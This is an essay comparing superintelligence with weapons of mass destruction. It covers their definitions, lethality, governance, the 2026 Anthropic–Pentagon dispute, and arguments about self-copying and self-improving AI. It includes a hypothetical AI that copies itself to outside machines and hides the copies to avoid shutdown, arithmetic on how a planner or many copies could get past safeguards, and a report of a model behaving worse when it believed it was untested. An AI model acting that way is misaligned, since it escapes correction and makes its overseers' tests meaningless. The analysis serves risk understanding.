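# Superintelligence compared with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

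## What are weapons of mass destruction, and what is superintelligence?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, radiological, biological and lethal chemical weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It does not exist yet. AI researchers, company heads and politicians have compared the two, especially since 2023, usually to urge governments to treat advanced AI as seriously as nuclear war or a pandemic. Others object that AI is not a weapon, and some think it is worse than any weapon because it could act and persuade by itself. People in these arguments often compare different things, whether the death toll, the way a bomb or a germ does its damage, or the treaties and inspections used to control such weapons.

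### The definition of 1948

The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 because it had to settle which weapons fell outside its remit. The definition covers atomic explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers any later weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

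The commission therefore classified existing weapons by type and future ones by effect, and it set no minimum number of deaths for either. As a result, a weapon of mass destruction can kill far fewer people than a conventional weapon. The nerve gas that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 counts as a weapon of mass destruction, although it killed only a little over a dozen people. In March 1945 American bombers burned down much of eastern Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people with ordinary incendiaries, which fall outside the definition. Tear gas is also excluded because it is not normally lethal. Because the definition covers only weapons, it leaves out disasters that nobody intends as an attack, such as a natural epidemic or a burst dam.

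The commission could have chosen a different definition. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, a one-paragraph news item, the American adviser Franklin A. Lindsay proposed covering "any instrument or invention" that could do damage on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Because that definition depends only on the scale of damage, it would have included inventions that nobody built as weapons.

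The clause on future weapons has had little use, though the UN General Assembly still cited it in 2017 in a resolution against new types of such weapons. The United States cast the only vote against an earlier resolution in 2008. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the US delegation remarked that no new weapon of mass destruction had appeared since the definition was agreed. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* argues that drone swarms may deserve to be treated as weapons of mass destruction.

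Some specialists think the category was a mistake from the start. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that grouping the weapons together makes each of them harder to control. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), he pointed out that chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal by weight than nuclear weapons, and suggested calling chemical weapons "weapons of terror" instead. The way the weapons work supports him, at least on lethality.

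### How the weapons kill, and what limits them

A nuclear weapon works through a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom (uranium-235 or plutonium), releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. A nuclear explosion occurs only if there is enough material (the critical mass) and the parts come together quickly and precisely enough. A hydrogen bomb adds a stage in which a fission explosion forces hydrogen to fuse, and its yield can be many times larger. Panofsky estimated that a one-megaton warhead over a big city would leave little intact and few people alive within five miles.

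Nuclear weapons kill people through blast, heat and fire, radiation at the moment of the explosion and, later, radioactive fallout. About 350,000 people were in Hiroshima when the United States bombed it on 6 August 1945. The City of Hiroshima estimates that 140,000 of them, plus or minus 10,000, had died by the end of that year. Burns caused about 60 percent of these deaths, and blast injuries and radiation about 20 percent each, according to the Hiroshima Committee's *Hiroshima & Nagasaki Bombing*. Officials who tried to trace each victim could confirm 88,978 deaths, as the Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported in *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll*.

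The difficulty of getting the material keeps most countries from building a nuclear bomb. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is the wrong isotope for a bomb, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, ranked getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the greatest single obstacle. It estimated that the cheapest open programme, producing one bomb a year, would cost about $200 million. Iraq had spent ten to twenty times as much on a secret one. Few states have overcome this obstacle. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, counted about 12,187 warheads held by nine states in January 2026.

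Chemical weapons poison people directly. Nerve agents such as sarin disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles, so victims convulse and then cannot breathe. Mustard agent blisters the skin and lungs, phosgene fills the lungs with fluid, and cyanide compounds keep the body from using oxygen. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

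The ingredients of chemical weapons are much easier to get than bomb material, since many have ordinary industrial uses. The difficulty is dispersing the poison. It does not multiply, so the number of victims depends on how much reaches people before the air dilutes it. Wind can carry it off target, rain can wash it down, and masks and protective clothing work well against it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in a 1993 companion study, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that chemical weapons would kill fewer well-protected people than ordinary explosives would.

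Biological weapons are living agents, mostly bacteria and viruses, that multiply inside the victim, so a very small amount can be enough to kill. But the agent has to survive storage and release, and the illness takes days to appear. That delay makes the weapon nearly useless to a general who needs results the same day, and it gives doctors time to treat people who have inhaled the agent. Toxins, the poisons that some organisms make, are a borderline case between biological and chemical weapons.

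The Office of Technology Assessment made rough estimates by modelling single attacks on a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre.

| Single attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Sarin, one missile | 60–200 |
| Sarin, one aircraft | 300–8,000, depending on weather |
| Atomic bomb of Hiroshima size | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1,900,000 |
| Anthrax, one aircraft | 130,000–3,000,000, depending on weather |

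The office called its own assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and the anthrax figures deserve the most suspicion. They are based on an attacker spreading the spores very efficiently and nobody downwind having any protection, and even then they vary more than twentyfold. Actual attacks have been far less deadly. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people.

Anthrax is infectious but not contagious, meaning that it can kill a person who inhales it but does not normally spread from that person to others. Most of the agents that armies considered were of this type. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this was because a contagious disease might spread too slowly to matter in a battle, might come back to the attacker's own population, and would probably strike neutral countries and allies, although a terrorist might not care about these drawbacks.

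When a disease is contagious, the amount released at the start hardly matters. If every patient infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. If immunity, vaccination or isolation pushes the average number of people each patient infects below one, the outbreak dies away. No biological attack has shown how far contagion can spread, but the natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed something like 50 million people (historians' estimates vary widely).

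### Superintelligence

No treaty defines superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building it, describes it in the essay *The Problem* (2024) as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. The more common wording, "nearly every intellectual task", is slightly looser because it would include a system that is very bad at a few tasks but out-thinks every human scientist, general and politician.

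"Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability. The term doesn't specify the system's goals, who runs it or whether it would hurt anybody. "Weapon of mass destruction", by contrast, is defined by the harm such weapons can do. Someone who believes that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore has to give a further argument, which nobody has to do for a hydrogen bomb.

MIRI argues that AI has no reason to stop improving when it reaches human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI more computing power simply by plugging in more chips. The essay's main precedent is the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training,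 without studying human games. Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. An AI could not practise running a country in this way. The Go programs therefore show that AI can quickly surpass human ability in a field, but not how many fields are like Go.

The number has been growing. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) reported from Silicon Valley in August that many specialists there expect AI to start training its own successors within a couple of years.

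### Misuse and loss of control

Warnings about AI mix two dangers that have little in common except the technology. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for their own ends. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, when they can no longer stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two, classing loss of control as a malfunction and listing malicious use under a different heading.

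Hacking is one way people already misuse AI. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools to attack computer networks. The tools are improving quickly. Bilge (2026), who writes for a campaign group, recounts in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating on the company's own scale.

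Full loss of control has to be illustrated with a hypothetical case. Suppose a company gives an AI system unrestricted access to its data centres and instructs it to keep a service online. The system infers that being switched off would interrupt the service, so it copies itself to machines the company does not own and hides the copies. The engineers notice and shut down their own machines, but the copies keep running. No one in this case is an attacker. The definition also requires that the engineers be unable to stop the system. If they found and deleted the copies the next morning, the incident would be a serious fault but not a full loss of control.

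Some cases would involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, a group might deliberately release a system with orders to do damage and then find that it cannot call the system back.

### How AI came to stand beside the bomb

Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, but for years it was mostly technologists who made such comparisons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) traces their spread to the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, which gained a million users within days and 100 million within months. Politicians suddenly needed a way to think about AI, and nuclear weapons were the obvious earlier example of a scientific triumph that could also destroy societies. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested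 an AI equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The best-known version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". They included the heads of several leading AI companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

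The signatories compared AI with nuclear war, which is an event, and with pandemics, most of which nobody causes. They were ranking priorities, not claiming that AI is like a nuclear weapon, though people often remember the sentence that way. They took no position on how AI might kill people or what would prevent it, which is presumably one reason so many of them could sign. Klyman and Piliero accept that both AI and nuclear weapons carry catastrophic risks but conclude that the differences outweigh the similarities, a view that is compatible with signing the sentence.

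### Three senses of "a different class"

The claim that superintelligence is in a different class from nuclear weapons may be about any of three things. The first is the size of the worst case, meaning how many people could die and whether the survivors could rebuild. The second is how the harm comes about, meaning what has to happen between the first cause and the deaths, and whether any person has to decide on it. The third is which defences work, and whether they prevent the harm, limit it or stop it once it has begun. In 1998 Panofsky compared biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in a similar way, by their lethality, the feasibility of defence and their military uses. For superintelligence, how the harm comes about is a better test than military use, because a system that nobody controls has no military use.

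Anthrax and the hydrogen bomb show that two weapons can be similar on one test and different on others. The Office of Technology Assessment's estimates suggest that a single attack with either might kill roughly a million people, but the two have almost nothing else in common. Anthrax causes an infection over several days, and a good mask or early antibiotics will save a person from it. A hydrogen bomb produces a fireball in an instant, and neither measure is any help against the blast. A Hiroshima-size bomb does harm in much the same way as a hydrogen bomb, but the estimated deaths differ by a factor of about 24.

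The tests are not wholly independent, because size can determine which defences are worth having. By Panofsky's account, British air defences in the Second World War shot down about one in ten of the attacking German aircraft. At that rate, only about 35 percent of a force is left after ten raids (0.9^10), which is ruinous for the attacker, and London survived. If the bombers had carried thermonuclear weapons, the same defences would not have saved the city, because the first aircraft to get through would have destroyed it.

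For AI, the answers also depend on which danger is meant. If someone uses an AI system to help grow a known virus, the AI has changed who can start an epidemic, but vaccines and isolation work no better or worse against it than before. They don't work against an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, so that danger needs different defences. The effects of a nuclear bomb on a city are documented, but Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths, so any estimate of its worst case has to rest on argument.

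## Is AI a weapon or a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Many people consider AI one, and some of them conclude that comparing it with weapons is a mistake. The disagreement became practical in February 2026, when the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

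Anthropic supplied Claude to the military, including for classified work, but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

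The courts have not settled who was right. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different rule, sided with the Pentagon two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and one analyst thinks the court probably will (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The lawsuits are about procurement law and constitutional rights, while the argument over whether AI is a weapon took place in essays, most of them from March 2026.

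### Amodei's comparison, taken literally

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell the H200, one of its advanced AI chips, to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

A few days after Hegseth's order, Ben Thompson considered what would follow if Amodei is right that AI will be at least as important as nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, he argued that international law restrains only countries that others can coerce, because no world authority enforces it. Nuclear weapons make a country very hard to coerce. The United States had just started bombing Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea. If a private company developed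 nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. Thompson argued that if AI is as important as Amodei expects, Anthropic is building up power that could one day rival the military's, and the government won't tolerate it. He saw only two outcomes. Either Anthropic leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

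Thompson's claim is about how states behave, and it would apply to a dictatorship as well as a democracy. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not company executives, should regulate the military. Thompson agrees, but he treats his own claim as separate and calls it "much more basic and brutal".

The argument has several weaknesses. Amodei was talking about exports, and he presumably meant that selling the chips would arm an adversary, which could also be true of selling radar or jet engines. Still, Anthropic can't dismiss the remark as a slip, because it has compared AI with nuclear weapons several times, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) pointed out in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*. The North Korean example is also less clear than it looks, because the country's artillery could already hit Seoul before it had a bomb, and that alone made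 attacking it very dangerous.

The biggest gap in Ben Thompson's argument, which he concedes, is that current AI models do not rival the US military. His argument gives a government a reason to move against a company that is about to have such power, but it does much less to explain why the US government moved against Anthropic in February 2026.

His own view of safety also departs from the nuclear comparison. He thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, so the world is safer if models are freely available, which few people would say about warheads. He does draw one more consequence from the comparison, and it is awkward for Amodei. If AI is as valuable as nuclear weapons and the United States keeps it from China, China's best move may be to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make the chips, so that nobody has it.

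### Weapons in the public's hands

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, reluctantly sided with Ben Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force because it cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. This is why Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. The owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop that person from destroying a city. People in the AI industry expect their most advanced systems to become at least that powerful, so in Smith's view a company that insists on full control of them is asking for permission to own nuclear weapons.

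Smith then makes a separate argument about the public's use of AI. A chatbot could only teach people how to do harm or persuade them to do it, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, can do the harm itself. Smith wrote that agents had become reliable only in the previous few months. He imagines people using them to crash cars, to turn industrial robots on workers, to send soldiers false reports that they are under attack and, in the worst case, to obtain an engineered virus. Anybody can use an agent without a licence, but he concludes that agents are weapons, or soon will be, and far more powerful ones than the tanks that the law already keeps from private owners.

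Smith suspects that governments have left AI agents alone mainly because nobody has yet committed an atrocity with one, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. He acknowledges the objection that agents might be like cars. A driver can kill people by steering into a crowd, but every country lets the public own cars because the economy would suffer badly without them.

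Cars and airliners are useful comparisons, but they count against calling AI a weapon. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments had airlines strengthen cockpit doors and screened passengers more thoroughly, but did not reclassify airliners as weapons. Whatever agents are called, Smith makes a good case that they are dangerous enough to regulate. However, the public can have cars partly because a car can do only limited damage. The 2016 lorry attack in Nice, among the deadliest of its kind, killed 86 people. If an agent could help someone kill a million, its economic value would have to be weighed against a much greater harm.

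### AI as industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel gave the fullest reply to Ben Thompson in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Patel says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too, because an army should not depend on technology that a supplier can switch off. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet in any war that Congress had not authorised. But he objects to the government trying to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms.

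Patel argues that AI is unlike a privately owned nuclear weapon, partly because a nuclear bomb does a single thing, whereas AI will have thousands of uses in every industry. He thinks industrialisation is a better comparison. The Industrial Revolution also led to aerial bombing, poison gas and eventually nuclear weapons. Free societies banned or regulated those weapons but left factories in private hands. He wants governments to treat AI the same way, by banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a human carried them out.

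His history is a little too simple, because democracies have commandeered general-purpose industry when they thought a war required it, within limits set by courts and legislatures. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make tanks and aircraft. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, though the Supreme Court made him give them back. The Defense Production Act, one of the laws the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also dates from that war.

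A ban on destructive uses also works mainly by punishing people afterwards. That is good enough for most crimes, but it gives little protection if a single offence could kill a great many people, or if the offender doesn't expect to survive it.

Patel himself thinks a ban on destructive uses would miss surveillance, one of the worst dangers, because it doesn't destroy anything. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras, and that an AI model could examine a frame from each of them every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Much of this surveillance would be legal, but until now there haven't been enough people to watch the screens. He therefore wants separate laws to limit what governments may do with AI.

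His other reason is that Anthropic has competitors. Ben Thompson's imaginary company is the only source of nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon could buy AI from about half a dozen firms. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work on the same day that Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The government's claim that it had to force one particular company to comply therefore looks weak for present AI.

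Competition does not reduce the danger to the public, because every additional supplier is another place where someone with bad intentions can get the technology. It may not protect the state forever either. Smith imagines several companies that each control a superintelligence, and he compares their owners to warlords who would hold the real power under nominal governments. Patel partly agrees. He writes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. But he doesn't expect such a monopoly, because he thinks there will be many competitors at every stage of the industry.

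### A useful technology can contain a weapon

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, rejected the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote that AI is "not a weapon at all". The most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most uses of AI, by contrast, are likely to be commercial, or military but harmless in themselves, such as helping officers make decisions. They accept that AI might make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction. But they point out that training more physicists would do the same, and governments do not regulate physics doctorates as weapons.

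Under the UN definition of 1948, Claude is not a weapon of mass destruction, since nobody built it as a weapon. Lindsay's broader proposal depended only on the scale of the damage, so it would include a sufficiently destructive AI system, however useful it was otherwise. The comparison of AI with doctorates is less convincing, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas a company can offer the same AI model to millions of people on the day it is finished.

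A technology with many uses can still be harmful. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it as a poison gas in 1915. Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why a private firm should be allowed to build something like a nuclear weapon for profit when American law forbids companies to build actual nuclear weapons. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said a company should find out which of the factory's products are unacceptable and work with the government to remove them. He gave the example of Anthropic testing its models' knowledge of nuclear technology with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons.

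This is a reasonable answer if the dangerous products can be separated from the rest. Uranium products can be separated this way, because fuel for an ordinary power station contains too little of the fissile isotope to make a bomb. The separation is harder with AI, because the same skill often makes a product both useful and dangerous. For example, an engineer who wants to repair software and a criminal who wants to break into it both need to find its flaws.

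Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Mythos, a general-purpose model so good at finding such flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a public version that relied on safeguards, but the government soon restricted that too for a time. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had already accepted the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch.

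That AI is a general-purpose technology is a good reason not to ban it outright, because a ban would sacrifice far more benefits than a ban on nerve gas. But we can infer very little from this about how bad the worst use of AI could be.

### By degrees or all at once

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that, regardless of how many uses AI has, it differs from nuclear weapons because its value depends on how well it performs, as with aircraft carriers, machine guns and combustion engines. A country with slightly better AI than its neighbour has a slight advantage, whereas a country's position changes as soon as it has a nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one.

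That is a fair description of AI so far, but small advantages can add up. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 with steamships and better guns, neither of which had transformed Britain's position when first invented. If AI improves by degrees, the balance of power could still change greatly, though no single day will mark the change.

They also concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence might have the all-or-nothing effect of a first bomb if it gave its creator a lasting lead, although they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea. This concession covers most of what concerns Ben Thompson and Smith, who are both worried about where AI is heading. Much of the apparent disagreement is between people describing the AI of 2025 or 2026 and people describing something that does not exist yet. AI already has many uses, and several companies already sell it, but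 a company powerful enough to defy the US military would need something close to superintelligence. Smith's claim about agents falls in between, because agents already act by themselves, but his examples of mass killing are still hypothetical.

Whether superintelligence would bring a sudden change depends on how long the leader would stay ahead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use those four years to take over the world. Patel expects AI companies' leads to be shorter, with many others able to match today's best models within a year. But an AI system that could do AI research, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor. The leader might therefore use a year's lead to get further ahead, and rivals would be catching up with a model it had already replaced. Nobody has shown which outcome is more likely, and the comparison with nuclear weapons can't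 settle the question.

### Private or state ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the state should own AI because a weapon of mass destruction is not safe in the hands of oligarchs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it might be better if the government were building human-level AI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Amodei is uncomfortable with private control but would rather share it with the government than hand it over, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

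The conclusion does not really follow, even for nuclear weapons. Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds the Trident missiles that carry American warheads, and few people worry that it will choose the targets. The state needs to control how a weapon is used, and it can do that without owning the manufacturer. This is harder with AI because the manufacturer keeps changing the product after the sale. Huamani reported that the majority of the appeals court thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing military work.

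People can also favour public ownership without thinking that AI is a weapon. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and a co-author propose turning the companies into public agencies if they cannot make enough money for their shareholders.

In practice, governments are taking control in smaller steps. The Cairo Review expects the United States to begin by demanding information about new models, then set conditions on their release, and then integrate AI companies into its military and intelligence work. The government would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis came. China has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through licences, state contracts and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers it depends on. On this view, the important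 question is who decides whether a model is safe to release, and that may not be the company's shareholders.

Patel distrusts the government with that decision as well. Officials could stretch a vague term such as "autonomy risk" to cover any model that refuses an unlawful order, and he thinks some refusals are worth having. In 1989 East German border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. An army of perfectly obedient AI systems would not act as they did. But an AI system that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one, so neither the company nor the state fully controls it. Smith's warlords have the same problem, because they rule the world only as long as their superintelligences obey them.

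## What changes when the danger can plan, copy itself and adapt?

A nuclear weapon can't refuse an order or act without one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI see this as one of many reasons superintelligence would be harder to manage. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the page *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists ten differences between superintelligence and nuclear weapons.

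Six of the ten differences concern the technology. Nuclear weapons don't make their own plans and aren't smarter than humanity. They don't copy themselves and are hard for people to copy. They don't improve themselves, and engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it. Another three differences concern people. Investors aren't paying companies to make the world's nuclear stockpile ten times larger every year, nearly everyone agrees that nuclear explosions kill people, and world leaders work hard to avoid a war that could kill their own families. The remaining difference is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to rebuild.

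The differences in how people respond to these dangers could disappear, for instance if governments came to fear superintelligence as much as they fear nuclear war. For now, financial incentives work against this. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine nuclear power stations that earn more the more highly their owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level the fuel ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone. In their scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can. The analogy describes the incentives well if AI has such a threshold, but it isn't evidence that it does.

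Comparing superintelligence only with bombs also makes it look more unusual than it is. Pathogens (organisms that cause disease) also copy themselves and change over time, and nobody can command them. The last column of the table describes what a superintelligence could do if someone built one.

| | Nuclear bomb | Nerve agent | Pathogen | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it plan? | No | No | No | Yes |
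| Can it copy itself? | No | No | Yes, inside a living host | Probably, on suitable computers |
| Can it improve or adapt? | No | No | Yes, by mutation and natural selection | Probably, by redesigning itself or designing a successor |
| Can experts predict its behaviour? | Mostly | Mostly, if they know the dose and the weather | Partly | Poorly, with present methods |

### Why planning matters

Suppose three safeguards protect a dangerous machine and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

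An accident can defeat several safeguards at once. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and the break-up set off several of the steps needed to arm one of its hydrogen bombs. A single switch prevented the explosion. Engineers therefore look for single causes that could make several safeguards fail, but whether an accident involves one of them is still a matter of luck.

An opponent that plans can deliberately look for the common cause. Suppose one administrator's password can switch off all three safeguards. A fire or a software fault would hardly ever expose the password, but an intruder will go after it first. If the intruder has one chance in twenty of getting it, the chance of total failure is at least one in twenty, fifty times the result of the multiplication.

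Even if the three safeguards have nothing in common, a planner can work on them one at a time. If each try at a safeguard has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker who has to beat all three at once will need a thousand tries on average, while one who can keep each gain and move on to the next safeguard will need about thirty. This assumes that nobody notices the failed tries, so an alarm that goes off at the first one is very valuable.

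Doctors use the same arithmetic against tuberculosis by giving several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a hundred million happens to resist one drug, and the same proportion resists a second, only about one in ten million billion resists both, and no patient carries that many bacteria. If a patient takes the drugs one after the other, the bacteria can become resistant to each in turn, and resistant strains have spread in this way. So evolution can also get past safeguards. But natural selection favours a mutation only if it helps straight away, whereas a planner can take a step that is useless until much later, like a burglar who rents the flat next to a bank.

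Human thieves and terrorists also plan, which is why nuclear sites have armed guards as well as protection against fire. The guards are at least roughly as clever as the thieves, and the bomb doesn't help the thieves get in. If a superintelligence tried to escape human control, the thing under guard would be doing the planning, and it would plan better than the guards. Whether it would want to escape is a separate question.

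### Copying and self-improvement

Every nuclear warhead needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so having one does little to help anyone get another. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that making a nuclear weapon in a laboratory doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. AI companies can do something close to that with a model. Amodei writes in his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a very advanced model could then run millions of copies of it.

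An AI system's owner can choose to make copies of it, but a system that copied itself against its owner's wishes would have to find powerful computers elsewhere and move its weights onto them unnoticed. A virus can spread more easily, since it can infect any susceptible person who comes close enough. But a useful mutation passes only to the descendants of the virus that acquired it, while copies of an AI system can share what they have found within seconds. If a thousand copies each make one independent attempt to get past a safeguard, with a one in a thousand chance of success, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and that copy can then share its method with the others.

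Bombs improve only when people redesign them. American scientists took seven years to get from the Hiroshima bomb to a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful. Pathogens evolve without human help, though they don't necessarily become deadlier. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950, it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become the most common because infected rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more rabbits.

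An AI system might be able to improve itself on purpose. MIRI argues that engineers can redesign software much faster than evolution can change a brain, so an AI that is good at AI research could make its successor better at AI research, and so on. The British statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Part of the process has started. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, and in early 2026 he thought one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years.

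Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next ones take six months, three months and so on, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. In practice, the shortage of chips and electricity would slow progress long before that. If each generation also requires twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel out, and every generation takes twelve months. Both assumptions are invented, but the second case shows that AI can do most of the research without causing an explosion.

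### Poor scientific understanding

Physicists have sometimes been wrong about nuclear weapons. In March 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, and the fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Still, the designers had planned the explosion, and their estimate of its size was off by a factor of two and a half. Epidemics are harder to forecast. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

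AI developers can predict quite well how a model's abilities will grow. Amodei notes that models improve steadily at almost every measurable mental skill as companies add computing power and training tasks. But the companies can't predict how a model will behave, because training is, in Amodei's words, more like "growing" something than "building" it. Researchers can identify tens of millions of features inside a model that correspond to ideas people would recognise. That is progress, but it is far from explaining why the model behaves as it does.

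Good test results are weaker evidence about AI than about any weapon in the table, because an AI may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. A bomb explodes the same way on a test site as over a city, and a nerve agent is no less toxic when chemists are watching. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

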